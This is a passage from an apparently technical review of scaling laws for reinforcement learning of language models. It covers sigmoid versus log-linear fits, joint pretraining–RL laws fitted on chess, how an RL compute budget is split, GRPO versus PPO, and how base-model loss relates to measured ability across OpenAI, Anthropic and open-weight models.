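This law has no ceiling below 100%, which conflicts with the sigmoids of Khatri and colleagues. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give an S-shaped alternative with a separate limit for each model size. When fitted to the first 30% of each run, this curve closely matched the rest. Their power law may therefore describe only the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. Researchers were still comparing sigmoid and log-linear fits in 2026. Tan and colleagues also sorted the training problems from easy to hard, so the shape of the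 curves may partly reflect the changing difficulty.

Repeating problems did far less harm than repeating text does in pretraining, probably because the policy writes new answers each time it returns to a problem. With the total amount of training fixed, models trained on each problem 25 times did about as well as models trained on more problems fewer times, and clear overfitting appeared only at 100 repetitions. The gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on code and science questions barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

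### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the gains from reinforcement learning can be predictable but small for the compute used. He cited OpenAI's two plots for o1, where each compute axis appears to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, using more compute to answer questions raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. A later plot for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold.

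Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he treated a hundredfold increase in training compute as equivalent to a thousandfold increase in compute for answering. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does for the same gain, matching one such step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

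Ord believed that progress had been affordable only because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total compute from 1.1 units to 2. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord thought that the leading companies were close to that point, and that further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

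The millionfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. Jones found that 10 times the training compute replaces about 15 times the compute during play, so 100 times the training compute replaces about 225 times the compute during play, not 1,000 times. Ord's rule then gives about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning compute instead of a million. Jones's figure also comes from Hex on a 9-by-9 board, so it may not apply well to language models.

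A reader commenting on a forum copy of the essay *How well does RL scale?* objected that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping, so an older model with 100 times as much compute per answer would not catch up with a newer one. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, and said this was his point, because most of the benefit then requires extra compute for every answer. He also conceded that his line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was stronger than he had intended.

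Another reader found a gap in Ord's explanation. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning gets from each operation, less than a ten-thousandth as much as pretraining. But a constant disadvantage shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training. Ord accepted this, and the two agreed that longer answers were a likely cause. R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, which alone would halve the slope.

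The same reader expected better training data to recover part of the loss, and guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. That is still a poor rate, but far better than needing a million times as much. Neither side had measurements that could show which estimate was right.

Khatri and colleagues' curves look very different from Ord's. With their values of B, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain on only four to five times the compute, then levels off. The difference may be partly because developers change the recipe as they use more compute. Longer outputs and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points and more than quadrupled C_mid, so a line through the best run at each level of compute would be flatter than any single run. Jones saw this pattern in Hex, where the best results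 from many S-shaped runs formed a straight line. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 and o3 to show whether the same thing happened with those models.

All these figures for language models come from problems whose answers a program can check. Gains may end sooner on other tasks, as they did in the ByteDance experiments by Shen, Liu and colleagues. Nobody has yet fitted ceilings to both kinds of task under the same training recipe, so the size of the difference is unknown.

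## 2026: joint laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted curves that each start from a finished base model. A developer can use them to decide how long to run reinforcement learning, but not whether the same compute would help more in pretraining. Answering that question requires a formula that covers both stages, and fitting one takes dozens of complete training runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this practical by training small models on chess instead of text.

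### A small copy of language-model training

The models represent each move in a chess game as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as castling or check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. They then learned to imitate worked solutions, in which the "reasoning" is a wordless list of possible continuations in chess notation, followed by the line to play.

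For reinforcement learning, the team used chess puzzles, each with one correct series of moves. The policy made eight attempts at each puzzle and earned a reward of 1 for an attempt only if every move was right. The team ran this stage 36 times, starting from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters after different amounts of pretraining.

### From pretraining loss to puzzle score

Within each run, the pass rate on puzzles of medium difficulty rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The joint formula predicts the height and slope of that line:

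R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the pass rate, C is reinforcement learning compute in operations, L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f(L) is the pass rate at 10^20 operations, where the last bracket is zero, and g is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in C.

The fitted version of f is 0.031 + 129.85·e^(−12.85·L), which gives:

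| Pretraining loss (nats) | Predicted pass rate at 10^20 operations |
| --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.45 | 43% |
| 0.412 (fitted irreducible loss) | 68% |

A small improvement in loss is associated with a large improvement in the final score. Loss also predicted the final score better than the starting score, explaining 98% of the variation in fitted pass rates at 10^20 operations but only 70% before reinforcement learning began.

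The gain per tenfold increase in compute, g, depended mostly on the amount of pretraining data. Shen, Li and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times the pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times the parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Models pretrained on more data therefore tend to score higher at a given level of reinforcement learning and improve faster from there.

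### Splitting one budget between the stages

The team compared the two stages by counting the operations each uses. Reinforcement learning takes about 10N operations per token, compared with 6N in pretraining, because the policy also generates the token (2N) and a reference copy of the model computes the token's probability (2N).

The researchers then fitted DeepMind's loss formula to their chess models and combined it with the joint law to score training plans they had never run. For each model size and total budget, they scored about 400 ways of dividing the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. In actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget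 grew.

The share rises because the returns to pretraining shrink as the loss nears its floor, while the formula gives the same gain for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A split somewhat different from the optimum gives nearly the same score. The best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the amount given by the loss formula alone.

All this assumes that the developer wants the first attempt to succeed. When the goal was to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, reinforcement learning added little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of compute. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the policy already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

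### How far the chess formula extends

Predictions were good within the range of sizes studied. For new runs with 32 and 410 million parameters, which played no part in the fit, the typical error was 2.3 percentage points. When the researchers left out all runs of one size and predicted them from runs of the other three sizes, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. The error for the largest size matters most because developers would want to extrapolate to larger models, and that size was only 3.4 times the next largest.

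Part of the problem is that f is steep. The loss formula has a typical error of about 0.01 nats, which moves the predicted pass rate by about 3 points at a loss of 0.50 and about 5 points at 0.45. The same error in loss therefore causes a larger error in the predicted pass rate as models improve.

The formula also predicts a run's overall score level much better than how its score changes during training. When the team left out one run at a time and also predicted its loss, the median R² within a run was −0.86. A negative value means that a flat line at the run's average would have fitted better. Shen, Li and colleagues point out that some runs barely improved, so even errors of 2 or 3 points give a very low R². This is a fair defense of using the law to predict scores, but its predictions of how fast a given run will improve have less support.

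Extrapolating to more reinforcement learning is also risky, because the fitted line has no ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already leveling off, and the link between pretraining and slope broke down. The team therefore limited its budget calculations to the range of compute it had observed. Only the runs with 20 million parameters, on a broader set of puzzles, lasted long enough to fit a sigmoid. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation, so pretraining may limit how much reinforcement learning can improve a model as well as how fast.

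The researchers also report a mistake in how their models tracked positions in long sequences during the imitation stage. Fixing it helped the smaller models most, so the mistake may have distorted the estimated effect of model size.

The researchers checked the pattern outside chess with one language model of about a billion parameters, saving 14 versions after 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. As in chess, versions with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions pretrained on more tokens improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size, it supports the role of data but can't test the rest of the formula. The constants and the best split have to be measured again for language.

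### Many answers or many updates

Once a developer has set a budget for reinforcement learning, it still has to be divided. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget as the total number of answers the policy writes:

C = P·n·M

where P is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of answers to each problem and M is the number of updates. With a million answers and 32 problems per update, a developer could write 8 answers to each problem and make about 3,900 updates, or write 512 and make 61. The team used about 120,000 GPU-hours on mathematics problems, with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, to find the best division.

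Runs with few answers per problem (n) improved fastest at first and then leveled off, while runs with more kept improving for longer. The best n rose with the budget until it reached a limit. For problems that the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the limit was 512, and values up to 2,048 gave no further benefit. The limit was lower for problems that the model solved at most 6% of the time. If every answer to a problem is wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so it did better with more updates on the problems it could sometimes solve. A smaller training set also lowered the limit, from 512 to 256 when 500 of the easier problems were used instead of 6,000.

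These numbers are far above the four to eight answers Hou and colleagues recommended. Automatic checks may be one reason, since extra answers cannot remove a reward model's errors.

The researchers found that generating more answers to each problem spread progress more evenly across problems. At equal compute, runs with 8 answers per problem left more problems almost completely unsolved than runs with 128. This is surprising because, for a single problem, a simple theoretical model favors more updates over more answers. With many problems, however, an update that helps with one can make the policy worse at another.

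The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of answers. On the easier problems, changing it moved the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of answers. On the harder problems, the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%.

The pattern also appeared with the other two models, but the numbers differed. On their easier problems, scores had leveled off or begun to fall by 128 answers. A developer can expect the best n to rise with the budget, but has to run small experiments to learn where it stops rising.

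### Settings that change with scale

The best learning rate depends on the batch size. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got the best results by increasing the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so they doubled the learning rate when the batch size quadrupled.

Zheng and colleagues looked for rules that hold as the total budget grows. In the games StarPilot and Craftax, they tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate with several model sizes at each of seven budgets, then fitted power laws to the best settings. A separate set of runs gave the law for model size. For ten times the compute, the laws imply these multiples:

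| Quantity | StarPilot | Craftax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Model size (operations per frame) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Frames of play | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Learning rate | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The best learning rate hardly changed, although the square-root rule would have raised it by 57% in StarPilot and 35% in Craftax. That rule may apply only when the batch grows while the total budget stays fixed.

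Forecasts of good settings worked well. Laws fitted to budgets of up to 10^16 operations predicted a batch size and learning rate for 10^17. The resulting policies scored 32.0 in StarPilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best combinations found by search. At 10^18 operations, the recommended StarPilot model was 31% too large, but this lowered its win rate against the best model by only about one percentage point. Predicting a good setting is easier than predicting a score, because settings near the best one give almost the same result. At 10^19 operations, a Craftax policy whose size and settings came from these laws scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark. The best published result had been 20.6%, from a policy trained on about a thirtieth as much play.

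The best algorithm can also change with scale. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) compared GRPO and PPO in more than 1,200 runs. GRPO, which the chess and *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments used, scores each answer against the average of the policy's other answers to the same problem. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The critic makes updates less noisy, but training it takes compute, and its mistakes push the updates in the wrong direction.

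Quadrupling the batch size also roughly halves the noise, but it doesn't correct the critic's mistakes. So PPO led at most small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. GRPO ended ahead in 6 of 7 comparisons with a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, but in only 6 of 16 with versions that relied on it lightly.

GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relies heavily on the critic at a batch of 4 attempts when the task lasted 5 actions, but needed 65,536 attempts when it lasted 200. For language models that carry out computer tasks by typing commands, PPO led at 128 attempts per update and the two were level by 2,048, though the team ran each of these experiments only once.

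The same reversal appeared with compute. At small budgets, PPO's critic saved enough attempts to make up for the compute used to train it, but at large budgets GRPO could match PPO with less compute. As with the larger batches that Khatri and colleagues tried, the results of small runs can therefore lead researchers to the wrong choice for large ones.

### Two curves through the same points

Shen, Li and colleagues describe progress with a straight line against log compute, and Khatri and colleagues with a sigmoid. The two are compatible over a short range, because any smooth curve looks straight if the range is short enough. Suppose a policy starts at a pass rate of R₀ = 0.2 and follows a sigmoid with ceiling A = 0.6, steepness B = 1 and midpoint C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours:

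R(C) = 0.2 + 0.4 / (1 + 10,000/C)

A researcher who measures it at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours gets 0.333, 0.400 and 0.467. Each doubling adds 0.067, so the three points lie exactly on a log-linear law. Extending both curves gives:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 20,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
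| 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

At 40,000 GPU-hours, twice the largest measurement, the predictions differ by 1.3 percentage points, which noise could hide. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they differ by almost 6 points. The line passes 100% at about 5 million GPU-hours, and at 1,000 GPU-hours it predicts a score below the policy's starting point.

The slope of the line also changes over the course of a run. Between 40,000 and 80,000 GPU-hours, the same policy gains 3.6 points, not 6.7. Slopes from different runs are comparable only if the runs are at similar stages. This is a reason for caution about the chess result that more pretraining data brings faster improvement.

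In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws on a 14-billion-parameter language model. They trained it once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350 updates, which took almost twice the compute.

Both laws fitted the average score over five benchmarks with an R² above 0.99, and individual benchmarks with an R² between about 0.85 and 0.99. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average, but less so for coding and planning. Khatri et al. and Tan et al. had mostly tested their curves on problems like those in training, so forecasting other subjects was a harder test.

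The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line than to the sigmoid. The other run leveled off as the sigmoid predicted, while the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Both runs used the same base model and algorithm, so a developer can't tell from those alone which curve to use.

The fitted ceilings were particularly unstable. The mathematics run's ceiling on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed. Adding coding problems to the training data lowered it to 90%. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the ceiling for the mixed run was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates. A prediction of the final score shouldn't depend on how compute is measured. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn that these values describe the shape of the fitted curve and do not establish long-run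 limits.

### Competing strategies

Their paper also offers a theory of why reinforcement learning should follow either curve. It starts from the observation that training changes how a model approaches a problem. Before and after mathematics training, the researchers collected 16 of the model's answers to each of 240 questions and had another language model group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

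One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given number of positions apart in a list. The original model used three methods, one of which was to sort the earlier numbers and search them efficiently. After training, all 16 answers used this method. Across questions, however, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though it might have appeared with more samples.

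In the theory, a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out:

probability of an answer = probability of the strategy × probability of the answer given that strategy

If the policy is already as good as it will get at carrying out strategies, further progress comes only from choosing a strategy that works. Let p be the probability of doing so on a training problem. The equations imply that the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Learning depends on comparing successes with failures, so it slows when nearly every attempt has the same result. As a result, p rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

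Training on one problem also changes which strategies the policy chooses on others. If the policy represents two problems similarly, training on the first shifts the log-odds on the second by a fraction of the shift on the first. Suppose the fraction is one half and the same strategies work for both. Training that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first problem then raises p from 0.5 to 0.75 on the second. If the second problem needs a different strategy, the same shift makes the policy worse at it.

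That could help explain why forecasts were less reliable outside mathematics. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 14% to 33%, but lowered its score on a test of using software tools from 31% to 23%. In one tool task, the original model made the single correct request. The trained model made the same request, but then generated a made-up reply and repeated itself, which counted as a failure.

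The theory can also explain why training sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the number of problems a policy solves at least once in many attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained on mathematics solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 27 before training. On a set of 100 planning problems, the number solved rose from 34 to 51. Training can make a rare but necessary strategy rarer or more common without teaching the policy any new ones.

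Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that both the sigmoid and the log-linear law approximate these dynamics when p changes over a limited range. If p moves from a to b, the error shrinks at least as fast as (b − a)² as the range narrows. The proof assumes that there is a single training problem, that the strategies within each group (working or failing) are equally likely, and that transfer to every test problem is positive. Real training runs meet none of these conditions exactly.

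The theory doesn't show which curve to use either. The guaranteed maximum error was smaller for the sigmoid in most of the cases the team calculated. But in one case, where p rose from 0.65 to 0.95, that error was 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line. Even when all the theory's assumptions hold, the fitted ceiling may differ from the score that training would eventually reach.

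## 2022 to December 2026: what loss predicts about ability, and what feedback adds

In the chess experiments, a base model's loss predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning to within a few points. Commercial language models do thousands of tasks, and their loss predicts less accurately how well they do them. As loss falls steadily, a test score may barely change for several generations of models and then rise quickly. Feedback can also raise scores a lot without changing the base model's loss, because researchers measure that loss before the feedback begins.

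### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, researchers began to call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the small models' scores would not have predicted it. Critics replied in 2023 that the way tests are marked causes many of these jumps. Suppose the answer to an arithmetic problem is 10 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

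| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Probability of the whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The score is e^(−10L), where L is the loss per token. The first drop in loss, of 0.15 nats, raises the score by about 2 percentage points, and a later drop of 0.12 nats raises it by 24. On a 100-question test, a model in the first row would score zero more often than not, so it would seem to have no ability.

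Taking −log of the probability of a correct answer gives 10L, which falls in proportion to the loss. OpenAI used the same transformation for GPT-4's programming problems. The transformation makes forecasting easier, but the jump still matters because a program with one wrong token may not run, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one users care about.

Some researchers also report that performance on a task becomes predictable only after the loss has fallen below a threshold. If so, a better scoring rule won't help a forecaster whose test models all have losses above that threshold.

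### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many standard benchmarks are multiple-choice, so no long answer has to be right in every token. Their scores are still hard to predict, for a different reason. A model usually counts as correct if it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. The score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Here are three models of increasing size answering the same two-option question, with made-up probabilities:

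| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Loss on right option | Right option's share of the two | Marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 67% | correct |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 45% | incorrect |
| Large | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2.12 | 60% | correct |

The loss on the correct option falls steadily, but the answer is marked correct, then incorrect, then correct again. The probabilities don't add up to 1 because each model also assigns probability to many continuations that aren't options on the test.

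Scoring a model's answer to a multiple-choice question takes several steps, and each one weakens the score's relationship with scale. The log probability of the right option tends to improve smoothly with compute. Dividing that option's probability by the total for all the listed options makes the score depend on the wrong options too, and their probabilities may rise or fall as models grow. Marking the answer correct or incorrect then discards the margin. To forecast accuracy, a researcher would have to know how much probability larger models will put on the wrong options, and a scaling law for loss doesn't predict this.

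Averaging over many questions and tasks removes some of the irregularity. In a set of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a power law related perplexity to the average error over a group of tasks. A developer can use such a law to predict roughly how good the next model will be overall, but not which tasks it will be able to do.

### From compute to test scores

Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two stages, as Meta did for Llama 3. They fit one curve that predicts loss from compute and another that predicts accuracy from loss. Errors from the two stages add up. If accuracy rises by 3 percentage points for each 0.01-nat fall in loss, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 nats makes the accuracy forecast off by 6 points, even if the second curve is perfect.

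In December 2025, researchers at Apple fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the number of training operations, without predicting loss first. Each point in their fit was the final accuracy of a model trained with a given number of operations. This method avoids adding one curve's error to another's, and the fit shows that benchmark scores can follow a regular curve even though results on a single question may not. But the fitted constants apply only to one benchmark and one way of training, so each new benchmark needs its own fit, whereas a single loss curve applies to every task that depends on the same base model.

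Both approaches describe models before most of their training on feedback. In February 2026, other researchers used a sigmoid curve to estimate the upper limit on models' scores after post-training, for a given pretraining budget. A limit is more useful to a developer than an average, because many released models have had little or poor post-training and pull the average down. This limit varies with pretraining compute, whereas the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues fitted applies to a single base model. Because the limit is estimated from existing models, a better way of learning from feedback could raise it.

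### OpenAI's loss figures

Laboratories rarely publish the losses of their commercial models, so until late 2026 outsiders could test these ideas only on open models. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in connection with a proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on.

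| Base model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| A 2026 model with major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |

The last two columns follow from the first. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress text, which is equivalent to training it to predict text. A good compressor uses few bits for likely tokens and more for unlikely ones, and the lowest possible average is the loss converted to bits. The same code would take up 23% less space with the newest model as the predictor than with GPT-3.5.

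These small differences in loss go with very large differences in ability, but the figures don't show which abilities appear at which loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

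### Loss against date

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses OpenAI had disclosed against release date and fitted two straight lines, excluding an internal OpenAI model from the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR's range is four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

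This is a trend and not a scaling law, because it tracks loss against time rather than against an input that developers can increase. How fast loss falls over time depends on how fast compute grows, how much training methods improve and when companies release their models. The trend can therefore bend suddenly even if the underlying scaling law stays the same. For example, suppose the loss is 0.90, of which 0.60 is irreducible, and the exponent for compute is 0.1. The loss falls by 0.04 if compute grows fourfold in a year, and by 0.11 if it grows a hundredfold.

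The commenter gw thinks something like this happened (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. The steep line would then reflect a company catching up, and there would be no reason to expect it to continue. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, only that METR should have considered it as the default explanation.

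In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) asks for a chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to explain the fall in a way that dates alone can't. If the 2026 models lay on the line through the older ones, more compute would explain the fall, but if they lay below it, OpenAI would have found better data or methods.

### Tokenizers and test data

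Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides the text. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 250 nats. If one tokenizer divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 320, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.78. That gap is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes its losses look lower. Several OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that the adjustment is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same figure.

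The same problem could affect OpenAI's own series, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the tokenizer change would account for some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

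The choice of test text is harder to correct for. Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code. This will make them better at predicting held-out code even if they are no better at anything else. He also suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested where progress in pretraining had come from. They combined model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. Because the training data varied, they could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. If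 data accounts for that much of the progress at commercial scale too, a loss measured on one kind of text will partly reflect which data a company chose.

A company could also change its models' loss without changing what they can do. Ivanov's November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but may otherwise be highly capable.

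### Equal losses and unequal abilities

In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure whatever that stage adds.

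His main evidence compares loss with AECI, an index of overall ability related to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss of base model | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
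| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model and had clearly the lowest loss, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

By a rough calculation, the difference in loss explains little of o3's lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and its loss is 0.028 nats lower, which is about 3.6 points for each 0.01 nats. At that rate, o3's loss, which is 0.002 nats lower than GPT-4o's, would add less than one point, but o3 scores 22 points higher. To add 22 points through pretraining alone, OpenAI would need to lower the loss by about 0.06 nats, which would take nearly three years at its pace before 2026.

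This rate comes from only two models, and it greatly overpredicts gains for later ones. At the 0.156 nats a year that METR measured in 2026, it implies a rise of 56 points a year on the ECI, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of the actual trend for leading models, cited by Ivanov, is 16.6. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in trend to match the one in the loss. So ability rose quickly at OpenAI while loss hardly moved, and then loss fell quickly without ability speeding up. A developer who had fitted a single curve from loss to ability would have mispredicted ability in both periods.

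### How much of the difference comes from feedback

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. It may not explain all of it, because reasoning models also write far more tokens before answering, which helps by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for answering and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months. Progress on three of its four measures sped up at about that time. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a kind of work that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This fits the idea that models improved most at the kinds of work they were trained on, but one test is weak evidence.

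Longer answers may also explain why the capability indexes did not rise faster when loss fell in 2026. In a research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that ability depends on how well the base model predicts and how well the finished model uses additional output. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. Progress in using additional output could have kept the indexes rising while loss was flat, and they could have kept the same pace in 2026 if that progress slowed as loss began to fall. METR presents this as a hypothesis, which cannot be confirmed until someone separately measures how well models use additional output.

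In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the ECI began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that almost all of the change came from OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, the method speeds up progress by roughly the same factor at each company that adopts it, which would be a kind of regularity. However, the data are sparse and noisy, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping with AI research.

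None of these figures relates ability to an amount of feedback. The closest comparison is between o1 and o3, because OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3. The score rose by 6.5 points from o1 to o3, compared with 15.5 from GPT-4o to o1. Two steps are too few to establish whether returns are diminishing, as they appear to be, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what else changed between the models.

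### Ability at a fixed loss

To estimate how fast models improve for reasons other than lower loss, Ivanov turned to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let him measure every model's loss on the same text. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted

score = a − b·L + c·t

Here the score is the finished model's ECI, t is its release date, and L is its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient of interest, c, is the yearly rise in score among models whose base models have the same adjusted loss.

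The estimate of c, the yearly rise in ability at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

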